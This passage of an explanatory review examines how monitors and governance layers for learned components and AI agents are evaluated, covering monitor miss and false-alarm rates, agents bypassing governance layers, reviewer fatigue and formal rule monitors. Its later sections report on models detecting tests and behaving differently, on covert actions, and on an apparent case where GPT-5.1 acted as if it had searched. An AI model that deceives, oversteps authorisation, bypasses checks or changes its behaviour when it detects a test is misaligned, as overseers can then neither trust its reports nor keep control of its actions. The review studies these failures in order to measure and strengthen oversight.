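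The new ranking is fragile because only about a dozen images contained a hazardous miss. The comparison has another problem, because safety gain plus residual hazard should be identical for all five monitors on the same images, but the sum ranges from 0.40 to 0.47 when every miss counts. Salvi and colleagues favour their own rule-based monitor, which had an availability cost of only 0.03 but a safety gain of zero on the hazardous misses. They argue that little hazard was left to remove because they had already excluded the conditions in which the detector was unreliable.

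### The same monitor under different returns

Guerin and colleagues tried two definitions of the returns in each of three applications. In the driving test, a simulated car had to brake for a pedestrian who stepped out between parked cars. The monitor stopped the car if image contrast fell too low or the detected boxes changed implausibly from frame to frame. The researchers ran the scenario 53 times with image faults such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels.

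In the landing test, a drone that could no longer determine its position searched for a safe place to land. A neural network labelled a low-resolution image and proposed landing zones. The monitor then re-examined each zone at full resolution and rejected any that contained roads or buildings. If no zone passed, the drone stopped its motors and opened a parachute where it was. Availability cost does not apply here because an emergency landing aims only to keep people safe.

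| Application and scoring | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, errors on each frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Driving, collisions and time moving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |
| Landing, unsafe zones rejected | 0.805 | 0.195 | – |
| Landing, safety of the zone chosen | 0.108 | 0.212 | – |

The driving monitor removes three-quarters of the hazard with little loss of driving time when it is scored frame by frame, but when it is scored by outcome, it prevents only half of the collisions and takes away 80% of the car's driving time. Frame-by-frame scoring misses most of this loss because it counts a false alarm on one frame as one lost frame, when the alarm actually stops the car for the rest of the run.

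The landing monitor removes about 80% of the hazard when measured by the zones it rejects, but only about a third when measured by where the drone lands. The first measure ignores the good zones that the monitor also rejects, which may leave the drone with only its parachute. For this reason, the safety gain was negative on some images.

The third application was image classification. One monitor used features from the classifier, and the other used features from an auto-encoder, a separate network trained to reconstruct images. When the task was to catch the classifier's mistakes, the auto-encoder monitor had a safety gain of 0.184, compared with 0.074 for the other monitor, but twice the availability cost. When the task was to catch images with altered lighting, its safety gain was again much higher. Scores on the lighting task don't depend on whether the classifier was right, so a monitor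 would score higher for rejecting dark images that the classifier had labeled correctly.

### What evaluators have to assume

Nobody can compute the full measures for a real car or aircraft, because the returns depend on everything that happens after an output, including how other road users react, and no model predicts that exactly. Guerin and colleagues therefore allow evaluators to approximate the returns with whatever they have, such as a simulator or a severity score for each type of error.

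Computing the measures also requires the correct output for every situation in the operational domain. Engineers cannot specify all of these outputs, which may be why they used machine learning. Evaluators instead average over a labelled dataset, assuming that it is large enough and resembles the conditions of use. Guerin and colleagues make this assumption in their experiments and accept that anyone using the measures in a real application would have to justify it. Dario and colleagues applied the three measures to their runway monitors using synthetic images, so their results depend on the same assumption.

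An unrepresentative dataset can distort all three measures. If the runway detector were wrong on 10% of images at some airport instead of 5%, and the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, residual hazard would double from 0.010 to 0.020. The results also apply only to the configuration that engineers tested.

The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) recommends replaying the same simulated scenarios with and without the monitor. It cites work in which simulation exposed safety violations that tests on recorded data had missed. But simulations don't fully match reality, and someone still has to label real-world recordings.

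### Whether acting on an alarm helps

When an agent takes many steps, an alarm is useful only if the response to it improves the run. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the recovery rate *r*, the share of failing runs that an intervention turns into successes, from the disruption rate *d*, the share of otherwise successful runs that it ruins. If the agent fails on a share *p* of tasks without intervention, intervening changes the success rate by *pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*, so it helps only when *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*).

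One study tested a critic, a small language model trained to predict failure. When the critic raised an alarm, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. The critic ranked a failing case as riskier than a successful one about 94% of the time. Even so, every version of the intervention cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate on a question-answering benchmark, from 64% to 38.5% or less. In a pilot on simulated household tasks with the agent Qwen-3-8B, intervention rescued about 12% of runs that would have failed (*r*) and disrupted about 56% of runs that would have succeeded (*d*). At those rates, intervention would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed 89% of the time, and the larger test found a gain of 2.8 points. The pilot's disruption rate was a rough estimate because it had only 50 tasks, with about five successes per run.

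A better-calibrated estimate of failure risk may not help either. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed household tasks to the same point and compared continuing, handing over to an expert and giving up. Where the estimated risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and giving up in 48%. The risk score could not distinguish these cases because the expert could rescue some high-risk runs but not others. Zhang and colleagues then trained a controller on the results of the interventions. On 300 new tasks, it handed over to a stronger model less often than a controller triggered by failure risk (35% against 48%) and succeeded more often (45% against 37%). The gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks.

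*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) calculated how many false alarms a robot's monitor can raise before its interventions waste more time than they save. In simulation, a robot arm could stop and reset when the monitor predicted failure. One robot policy failed on 13.7% of attempts, or 0.159 failures per success. Stopping a failure immediately would save 0.227 of the time a reset takes, while a needless reset would waste about 1.30 times the reset time, including the fresh attempt. A detector that caught every failure immediately would therefore break even at a false-alarm rate of 0.159 × 0.227 ÷ 1.30, or about 2.8%.

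A real monitor that watched for lack of progress caught 88% of the failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220. This left less time to save, so the break-even false-alarm rate fell to 1.0%. The monitor's actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%, so the robot would have done better without it. On the two main test sets, none of the monitors showed a clear saving over never intervening, although most did well on standard detection metrics.

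Every failure in these simulations was a timeout, which only wasted time. A robot that could injure someone would justify far more false alarms. When the only fallback was to continue, 14 of 66 failed runs contained a point from which the robot had a good chance of success. Adding a short scripted manoeuvre, in which the robot released the object and backed away, raised that to 34.

A retry can also succeed by luck. For coding agents, *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure and comparing actions over the same number of attempts.

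### Detection, false alarms and coverage

Evaluating a layer that checks actions requires both a detection rate, the share of harmful actions it stops, and a false-alarm rate, the share of harmless actions it stops. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both rates for a classifier that checks the actions of the company's coding agent. The classifier's fast filter checks each action, and a slower stage rechecks the ones the filter flags.

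| | Harmless actions blocked | Overstepping actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The false-alarm rate comes from 10,000 real tool calls by employees. The miss rate for overstepping, where the agent did more than the user had authorised, comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, then out of every 100,000 actions the two stages would block 83 of the 100 harmful ones and about 400 harmless ones. This means 17% of the blocks would be justified, compared with about 1% for the fast filter alone.

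These rates apply only to actions that reach the classifier. File reads and edits inside the project folder skip it, as do commands that the user's own narrow rules allow. If 5% of harmful actions skipped the classifier and it missed 17% of the rest, the layer would stop 79% of all harmful actions.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a measure called mediation coverage, which is the share of seven points in an agent's work, from forming a plan to recording the action, at which the layer can intervene. A layer that can intervene only when a tool call runs scores one-seventh, even if every call passes through it. Evaluators therefore also need the share of actions that pass through the layer. A shop could estimate this by comparing its payment records with the layer's log. If 1,000 refunds left the account and the log contains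 990 of them, the agent or someone else bypassed the layer ten times. This comparison can't establish that bypassing the layer is impossible, which would require a proof.

The same proposal separates false denials from correct ones, since the layer is supposed to issue correct denials. The proposal reports no measurements, and in practice someone has to decide which denials were false.

### Speed, fallback and recovery

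The delay that a check adds to every action is different from the time between a violation and the intervention. A refund policy that runs before payment adds a small delay and prevents the violation. An overnight audit adds no delay but may not find a wrong refund until 12 hours later. For a moving vehicle, the time to detect the problem, decide and complete the fallback must be shorter than the time left to avoid harm.

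*Think Before You Act* (2026) reports an average of 0.65 seconds per governance decision in a supply-chain system where steps take seconds or minutes. A car at 50 kilometres an hour would travel nine metres in that time. For this reason, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* recommends reporting the delay as a share of the time the action takes. Averages can also hide the delay caused by unnecessary checks. In *Beyond Autonomy* (2026), a system with three levels of checking mistakenly sent simple read requests to the middle level. These requests made up about 3% of the tasks at that level, and the mistake added a median of 4.2 seconds to each request.

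An intervention removes hazard only if the fallback works. If the aircraft's backup navigation failed one in ten times that the monitor stopped a wrong position, the safety gain in the 1,000-output example would fall from 0.040 to 0.036. Ferreira and colleagues found that most monitoring studies do not examine what the system does after the alarm. They warn that handing control to a human driver can be hazardous when a fast reaction is needed, and that emergency braking may be unsafe on a motorway. Evaluators should therefore test the fallback in the conditions that trigger it, since fog that blinds the detector may also affect the driver who has to take over.

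Recovery measures what happens to a task after the governance layer intervenes. When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. The share of blocked tasks that still finish correctly, and the number of extra attempts they need, would show how well this works for other agents. Recovery is harder once an action has taken effect. For example, a refund is simple to stop before payment, but reversing it later means getting money back from the customer. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) includes rollback, recovery and human override among the duties of a governance layer for robots. Engineers can test each by injecting faults and recording how often the robot returns to a safe working state and how long it takes.

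### The load on human reviewers

The escalation rate is the share of actions that the layer sends to a person. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* recommends a target range instead of the lowest possible rate, because too few escalations leave serious actions unchecked and too many exhaust the reviewers. *Think Before You Act* reports no false escalations, but its two errors at 95% accuracy imply a test of about 40 decisions. A test that small could easily show no false escalations even if the true rate were several per cent.

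Reviewers also become less reliable as requests accumulate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused an agent's requests, one of which was secretly a dangerous command. They refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own data at risk, so people protecting real projects may be more careful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. Still, an evaluator who assumes that escalation always leads to a correct decision will overestimate the safety gain.

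The average load can hide dangerous peaks. Suppose a reviewer can handle 12 cases an hour and normally receives 10. If 30 cases an hour arrive for two hours, a backlog of 36 builds up, and it takes another 18 hours to clear after arrivals return to normal. Peak arrivals and the longest waiting time matter more here than the daily escalation rate.

Waymo's robotaxis had this problem during a power failure in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. The cars treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) describes cars freezing and causing traffic jams.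 A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars before the rest could move. A test of one car waiting for confirmation would not have revealed this dependence between cars.

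## Why learned components are hard to evaluate formally

To evaluate conventional software, engineers write a specification, prove that the code meets it or run tests that cover the code, and reuse the results until something changes. They also assume that the program behaves the same way in a test as in use. Learned components undermine every part of this routine. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) attribute much of the trouble to the fact that a learned component's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, whereas the design of conventional software determines what it does.

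Some of the resulting obstacles arise because formal evaluation takes a lot of computation, and faster computers or better algorithms could reduce them. Others are fundamental, and no amount of computing would remove them.

### No formula for a pedestrian

A tool that verifies neural networks needs a specification, which *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines as a pair of conditions, one defining the inputs the guarantee covers and the other defining acceptable outputs. The verifier then either certifies that every covered input gives an acceptable output or returns a counterexample. For a pedestrian detector, the first condition would have to pick out every image that contains a pedestrian. Nobody can write that condition as a formula over pixel values, which is why the task is given to a trained network.

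ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is an exception because it already existed as conventional software, with a large table that turned sensor measurements into manoeuvre advice. A neural network that replaces the table has to meet the same requirements, and researchers used a tool called Reluplex to check a network against some of them. Bloomfield and colleagues expect the same approach could suit some planning components, but not perception.

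For perception, researchers have mostly verified a substitute property called pointwise or local robustness. A classifier is robust at an image *x* if it gives the same label to every image within a distance *η* of *x*. Verifying this doesn't require a definition of a pedestrian, but it gives little evidence that the classifier recognises pedestrians correctly. If the network mislabels the original image, a proof of robustness shows only that it makes the same mistake on every image within that distance. The choice of *η* is arbitrary, and the usual measures of distance match human vision poorly, so of two images equally far from the original, one can look identical to it and the other plainly different. Bloomfield and colleagues could not find a safety claim about autonomous vehicles that pointwise robustness would support.

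A more promising approach is to specify the allowed perception error instead of the object being perceived. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses perception contracts, which list the outputs a perception component may give for each true state of the system. For example, when an aircraft is 2 metres left of the centreline, a contract might allow any estimate from 1.5 to 2.5 metres. Engineers can then try to prove that the controller is safe for every estimate in that range. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) derives such ranges from data and uses them to calculate which states the vehicle could reach.

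The range has to reflect how the real network performs. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) criticises an earlier method for offering no formal guarantee connecting actual perception errors to safety. Contracts also work better for quantities that engineers can measure independently, such as a position, than for judgements about what an object is. Even a list of permitted misjudgements would need to account for their consequences. Farrell and colleagues point out that mistaking a give-way sign for a stop sign may be far less serious than mistaking it for a 30 mph sign.

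Language-model agents raise the same problem with conditions stated in words. A rule for a car might refer to a "busy intersection", but what counts as busy differs between rush hour and 2 a.m. Barke and Murali (2026) note in *Agents as Software* that developers can now ask a language model to judge such conditions, which makes checking easy, but the judgments are hard to trust. The specification then depends on another learned component.

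### Too many inputs to list or cover

There are 256^10,000 possible greyscale images of only 100 by 100 pixels with 256 brightness levels, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Describing scenes by their conditions instead of their pixels reduces the number, but twenty conditions such as rain, glare and traffic, with three levels each, still give about 3.5 billion combinations.

Testers of conventional software don't try every input, so they measure coverage, such as the share of the program's branches that the tests execute. Each branch of a hand-written program usually handles a different case, so a branch that never ran usually means a case nobody tested. But a typical image network performs the same multiplications and additions on every image, so a test with one photograph can execute nearly all of the code without revealing anything about how the network handles cyclists at night.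 Testers could instead count how many of the network's neurons become active, but a neuron may not correspond to a case the designers care about.

Verifiers avoid listing every input by analyzing whole regions of inputs at once, but the computation required limits the size of the networks they can handle. Deciding which regions matter is also difficult because the specification is missing. At the workshop that Farrell and colleagues describe, specialists did not settle how many tests are enough or what would count as meaningful coverage.

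For chatbots, one way around the problem is to sample real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write the next reply. Coverage depends on how many conversations the evaluators sample and whether their audit notices misbehaviour in the replies. In a retrospective test, the audit found "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. That behaviour was relatively common, so finding it is weak evidence that the method would catch rarer ones. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

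### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Test results are most informative about inputs that resemble the tests. When a sorting program works on lists of ten and of a thousand numbers, engineers can read the code to see why it should also work on lists of 500. They have no comparable reason to trust a learned component outside its training distribution, the range and frequency of situations in its training data. Farrell and colleagues give the example of people carrying umbrellas, who may be rare in the data. New kinds of road furniture are even harder to handle, because the component may have no correct label for them. When the component is in use, the right answer may also be unknown, so errors can go unnoticed.

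Designers often respond with a monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs, but the component may handle an unfamiliar input correctly. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 images are unfamiliar, and that a detector errs on 20 of those and on 30 of the 900 familiar ones. A monitor that flagged all the unfamiliar images and no others would catch only 20 of the 50 errors and would reject 80 correct outputs. Farrell and colleagues give an example of an error involving familiar objects, in which a system mistakes a picture of a person on the side of a moving bus for a pedestrian crossing the road.

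A wrong output isn't always dangerous. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) gives the example of a car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck but still keeps a safe distance. Monitors for unfamiliar inputs, for mistakes and for hazards therefore solve three different problems.

A finite dataset cannot show how a learned component will behave in situations missing from the data unless engineers assume something about how those situations resemble the recorded ones. Statistical limits on perception error also need such an assumption because they come from data. Restricting the operational domain reduces the number of unfamiliar situations, and more data can fill known gaps, but neither removes the need for the assumption.

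### Agents that vary from run to run

Engineers normally reproduce a failure by repeating the test, and they confirm a fix the same way. With a language-model agent, the repeated test may pass even if nobody has fixed anything.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on 11 laboratory and household tasks in which a harmless instruction hides a hazard. In one task, a colleague asks the model to put everything that needs to be kept cold in the fridge, but one item is a *Salmonella* culture and the fridge is for reagents. Each model attempted each task ten times in each of six settings, from a chat about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated robot arm. The objects stayed in the same places, so the ten runs differed only in the model's random sampling.

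In 59 of the 66 combinations of task and setting, the published total of unsafe runs is not a multiple of ten, so at least one model must have acted safely on some of its ten runs and unsafely on others. Repeated runs by Rabanser and colleagues showed that turning the randomness down doesn't fully remove this variation.

Agents also choose their own execution paths. With 10 tools and 20 steps, an agent can make 10^20 different sequences of tool calls, not counting their arguments. Barke and Murali propose recording each run as a log of events and writing specifications about the log. They identify two difficulties that are rarely as severe in conventional programs.

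One difficulty is that a single run can produce several valid logs. Suppose a rule forbids acquiring a file twice without releasing it in between, and an agent that holds the file passes it to a sub-agent. The run obeys the rule if the log records the agent's release before the sub-agent starts, but breaks it if the log records the release after the sub-agent finishes. Another difficulty is that logs leave things out. An agent that reads an email, leaks a password and sends a reply satisfies a rule that mentions only reading and replying. Denying actions by default, as AWS's policy engine does, would help if the governance layer can observe the leak.

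Variation by itself mostly means that evaluators need more runs, because they can repeat a test and estimate how often each outcome occurs. Barke and Murali also argue that agents don't need to be deterministic. Operating systems switch between tasks in an unpredictable order, and engineers still make them dependable by limiting what can happen under any order. Similarly, if evaluators can prove that every path an agent could take obeys a rule, they don't need to predict which path it will take.

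### Evidence that expires

When engineers change one module of a conventional program, they can often trace which other parts depend on it and retest only those. But retraining a network can alter all of its weights at once, and adding a sentence to a prompt may affect unrelated tasks. Some agents also change between tests without a developer update, since they can revise their own memory, instructions or code during a run.

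Connecting a model to a new tool can invalidate earlier evidence even when the model stays the same. In Alt's tests, the share of runs with a hazardous action rose from 14% in chat to 47% when the models controlled a simulated arm, even though every setting included the information that revealed the hazard. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the share rose from 2% to 80%. In one task, the robot had to move a knife when the only free space was a child's toy box. Models chose the toy box in 4 of 240 runs that required a single answer, but in 69 of 120 runs that let them act step by step.

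The three closed-weight models showed no measurable increase overall, so a new interface doesn't always invalidate old results. But evaluators could only learn this by repeating the tests. Testing whether the models recognise hazards would not have been enough, since they flagged the hazard before acting in 73% of the unsafe runs.

Williams and colleagues tried to forecast the effect of model updates by simulating deployments, using conversations with one GPT-5 model to predict its successor's misbehaviour. Among types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, partly because many rates had hardly changed. The worst forecast put calculator hacking at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate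 was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how the tools behaved. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so better engineering could make such forecasts considerably more useful. Farrell and colleagues recommend designs that let engineers verify parts separately and recheck only what a change affects. Better forecasts and separate verification both reduce the work needed to gather new evidence, but neither makes the old evidence valid for a changed system.

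### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently in a test than in use, because the text it receives can reveal that it is being tested. A brake pad doesn't have this problem, since it performs the same on a test rig as it would under equal load on a road.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 records of conversations and agent runs as tests or real use. They scored each model by how often it rated a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each closed-weight family scored highest in that family. Williams and colleagues found a sharper contrast with GPT-5.2, which classified at least 98.9% of runs from each kind of traditional test as tests, but only 5.38% of production conversations. Its reasoning often mentioned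 obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily act on that recognition, and the evidence on whether models do is mixed. In experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert actions, and adding reasoning about being tested reduced them. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) treats this as direct evidence that recognition affects safety results. By contrast, Knecht and colleagues, cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), found that similar changes had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. The results may conflict because models differ. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites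 research in which recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it varied independently.

Evaluators can't rely on a model's responses to show whether it suspects a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open-weight models whose internal activity distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones. On an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign that it suspected a test. The internal activity also barely predicted which responses would contain such a sign, with correlations below 0.19.

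An average score cannot show whether a model behaves differently in tests than in real use, however many runs go into it. Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of some behaviour in test-like conditions minus its rate in conditions that resemble real use. Suppose one model behaves well in every test and badly in every real task, while another behaves well half the time in both. Over an equal mix of tests and real tasks, both score 50%, but the differential for good behaviour is 100 percentage points for the first model and zero for the second. A model can also appear to meet a safety limit that it exceeds in real use. If the limit is 10% and the model misbehaves in 5% of tests, it appears to pass, but if testing suppresses misbehaviour by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%.

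The main remedy is to make tests more realistic. Alt found that models often suspected a test if they met a hazard straight away, so Alt put one or two ordinary tasks first. Williams and colleagues simulated deployments in which three measures of test recognition were within 2.6 times their rates in production. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a check that needs fewer resources. It compares how often a model mentions being tested during evaluations with how often it does so in real traffic. The rates were similar except in tests that tried to trick the model into breaking its rules. This check can miss suspicions that the model doesn't express.

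Test environments can also become less convincing as models improve. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, built one that imitates a coding agent's work inside a company, and the models in that study could not reliably tell its records from real ones. When UK AISI assessed the newer Claude models Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, it found that all the models it tested could reliably distinguish its scenarios from real use when asked. It saw no spontaneous sabotage of safety research, but could not rule out that the models would behave differently outside a test. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

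### The workshop's list of challenges

In the workshop report by Farrell and colleagues, specialists begin their list of verification challenges with modelling open, changing environments. They also list learned components that lack explicit meaning and depend heavily on their data, and the gap between simulations and physical hardware. They want runtime monitors that can express complex requirements and still run efficiently. Even when engineers can verify a network in isolation, turning the result into a guarantee about the whole system remains an open problem. Combining proofs, simulations and physical trials into one convincing argument is also unsolved.

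The wider concerns include standards that don't suit systems that learn or adapt, and a shortage of shared benchmarks. The roadmap puts languages for specifying what components assume and guarantee 10 to 20 years away, and broad regulatory acceptance more than 20 years away. The list of concerns doesn't include test recognition, perhaps because the discussions took place in June 2024 and most of the case studies were robots.

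More computing power would help with several of the obstacles by allowing larger proofs, more repeated runs and faster retesting after updates. It would not supply a definition of a pedestrian, data from situations nobody has recorded, or proof that a test contains no clue a model could recognise.

### What a governance layer removes

Engineers can sometimes verify the governance layer and leave the learned component unexamined, depending on what the layer has to check. For example, an online shop's layer might deny any refund of $500 or more, a rule that engineers can verify without evaluating a learned component. But if the layer also uses a learned component to judge from a photograph whether the product is damaged, they have to evaluate that component too.

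| Obstacle | Rule about the amount | Learned check of the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Missing specification | Removed, because the amount is a number | Remains, because no formula defines damage |
| Number of inputs | Removed, because one comparison covers every amount | Remains for all possible photographs |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Removed for the amount | Remains, for example with a new product |
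| Variation between runs | Removed, because the same call gets the same decision | Depends on the model, since a language model may change its verdict |
| Updates | Remains for changes to the rule, gateway or payment tool | Remains for those changes and for retraining |
| Test recognition | Removed, because the comparison is the same in a test | Possible if a language model is the judge |

The shop can show that no single refund reaches $500 by checking that the rule is correct, that every payment passes through the gateway and that the tool pays the amount in the call. This requires no evidence about the agent's language model and is a much smaller task than evaluating it, but the result is also narrower. The shop still has to evaluate the model to show whether customers get the right refunds and how many valid requests the agent will handle.

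Physical systems can have simple safety requirements that are hard to check in advance. Sharifi and colleagues studied an aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to follow the centreline while taxiing. The aircraft must stay within 5 metres of the line, so its safety score is its distance from the line in metres minus 5, and a positive score is a violation. Satellite navigation can supply the true distance, so engineers can write the safety requirement in terms of the aircraft's position, even though they can't write it in terms of the camera's pixels.

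The monitor has to predict a violation early enough to prevent it. It forecasts the safety score from the network's recent outputs, recent scores and conditions such as cloud cover, and it uses the pessimistic end of the forecast. However, the forecaster is itself a deep neural network trained on simulated runs, so engineers would have to show that it still works on an unfamiliar runway and test it again after retraining.

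Bloomfield and colleagues recommend safety monitors because monitors reduce the trust that engineers must place in any one learned component. A monitor and the component it checks may still fail together, so the researchers recommend using experimental data, where possible, on how often that happens. When the monitor is also learned, an evaluator needs evidence about these joint failures as well as evidence about the monitor and the component separately.

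## Proofs about the governance layer

A proof about a governance layer assumes nothing about what the learned component will do. It shows that the layer and its fallback keep the system within its rules whatever the component proposes at any moment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) observes that simple means may be enough to enforce safety on a learning algorithm with complex inner workings. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) presents such enforcement as a practical addition to testing and design-time proofs while complete verification of realistic learned systems is out of reach.

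Every proof about the governance layer shows that a rule holds if certain assumptions hold. The proofs are often short, so most of the work in judging them is checking the assumptions.

### Monitors built from a rule

Runtime verification checks a running system against a formal rule. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024) describes it as a lightweight method that gives precise information, but only about the runs it observes.

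In *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (2022), Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues built the monitors for the space-debris robot, whose arm is designed to catch spent rocket motors. They wrote each requirement in a restricted form of English, which a NASA tool called FRET translated into temporal logic, a notation that describes order in time with terms such as "always" and "once". They then turned the formulas into automata, small programs that move between a few states as events arrive.

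One requirement is that the camera's point cloud, a three-dimensional picture of the target, must never be empty. The monitor starts with the verdict "satisfied so far". If an empty cloud arrives, the verdict permanently becomes "violated". If the run ends without one, the verdict becomes "satisfied". Another requirement allows the gripper to close only near the chosen grasp point. When the gripper closes, the verdict changes to "violated so far", and it returns to "satisfied so far" if the next event confirms that the gripper is near that point.

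Checking one run with a monitor takes far less computation than model checking, which examines every run that a model of the system could produce. But the verdict is guaranteed to be correct only for the events the monitor received, so engineers have to assume that those events are accurate, complete and in the right order. To prevent violations as well as report them, the layer also has to hold each action until the monitor returns its verdict.

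Monitors can also support other proofs. *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (2020) proves properties of the interface between a simulated Mars rover's decision-making program and its environment. During each run, a monitor checked whether the environment met the proof's assumptions.

### No external email after reading restricted data

Suppose a company's agent has two harmless tasks. In one, it reads a restricted contract and writes a note in an internal file. In the other, it reads a public price list and emails it to a customer. The company wants to allow both but forbid any external email after the agent has read restricted data.

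Per-action access control allows or blocks each action based only on the agent's identity and the type of action. If an agent has one harmless task that requires restricted reads and another that requires external emails, both actions must be allowed. The agent can then read a restricted contract and email a customer afterwards. Any set of permissions that blocks this sequence also blocks one of the harmless tasks. Inspecting the email's text helps only partly, because a filter may recognise an account number but miss a paraphrased contract term.

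In temporal logic, the rule is "always, if the agent sends an external email, it has not read restricted data before". A two-state monitor can enforce it.

| State | Agent proposes a restricted read | Agent proposes an external email | Agent proposes anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (initial state) | Allow and move to Restricted | Allow | Allow |
| Restricted | Allow | Deny | Allow |

The monitor starts in the Clean state, before the agent has read any restricted data. The first restricted read moves it to Restricted, and no later action moves it back. The monitor is therefore in Clean exactly when the agent has read no restricted data, and it allows external emails only in Clean. So it never allows an external email after a restricted read, whatever the language model proposes and however long the run is. The monitor also never blocks an action that the rule allows.

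The rule also blocks harmless emails, though. Once the agent has read the contract, it can't even email a customer about opening hours. The company could let a reviewer's approval return the monitor to Clean, but this would weaken the guarantee to "no external email between a restricted read and the next approval".

The monitor's state also has to follow the data. If the agent passes the contract terms to a second agent whose monitor starts in Clean, the second agent can email them. The same thing can happen if the agent saves notes about the terms to its long-term memory and its monitor resets before the next task.

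### Policies on execution paths

Kaptein and colleagues generalise this kind of rule. In their framework, a policy is a function of the agent's identity, its path so far, the action it proposes and a shared record of what other agents have done. The function returns a score from 0 to 1, meant to be the probability that the action would violate the policy. Access control is a special case that does not depend on the path, the content of the action or the shared record.

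Some violations are visible only in the shared record. For example, a bank may separate an advisory agent, which knows about pending deals, from a trading agent. If the advisory agent delegates a task to the trading agent, both may stay within their own permissions while their exchange violates that separation.

Policies must be deterministic so that an auditor can reproduce each decision from the log. Most policies don't need the whole path, because the engine can keep a few values for each task, such as the highest sensitivity of any data read, whether a person has approved the work, and the number of steps taken. The email monitor's state is one such value.

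If several policies apply to an action, the engine estimates the probability that at least one is violated by combining their scores *π*₁, *π*₂, … into 1 − (1 − *π*₁)(1 − *π*₂)…. This formula is correct only if the violations are independent. Ten policies that each return 0.1 give a combined score of 0.65, but the true probability could be 0.1 if all ten flag the same problem, or as high as 1 if no two violations can occur together. Kaptein and colleagues warn that many low scores could together block an action that no single policy would block.

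The organisation then tries to get as much useful work as possible from its agents while keeping the expected number of violating tasks below a budget. The proposed total can miss risky steps because it counts only the score at each task's last step. Under the paper's sample policy on data leaks, an external email can score highly, but any step that sends nothing outside scores 0. A task in which an agent sent a risky email and then closed a ticket would therefore add nothing to the total. Counting the highest score in each task would avoid this.

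The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, whereas other researchers have tried rule-based systems such as AgentSpec on agents. Kyvvu, a company all three authors belong to, has built an implementation, but its scores indicate severity and nobody has calibrated them against actual violation rates, so the budget doesn't yet correspond to a measured risk. Yes-or-no rules such as the email rule don't have this problem because their scores are always 0 or 1.

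### When the facts are uncertain

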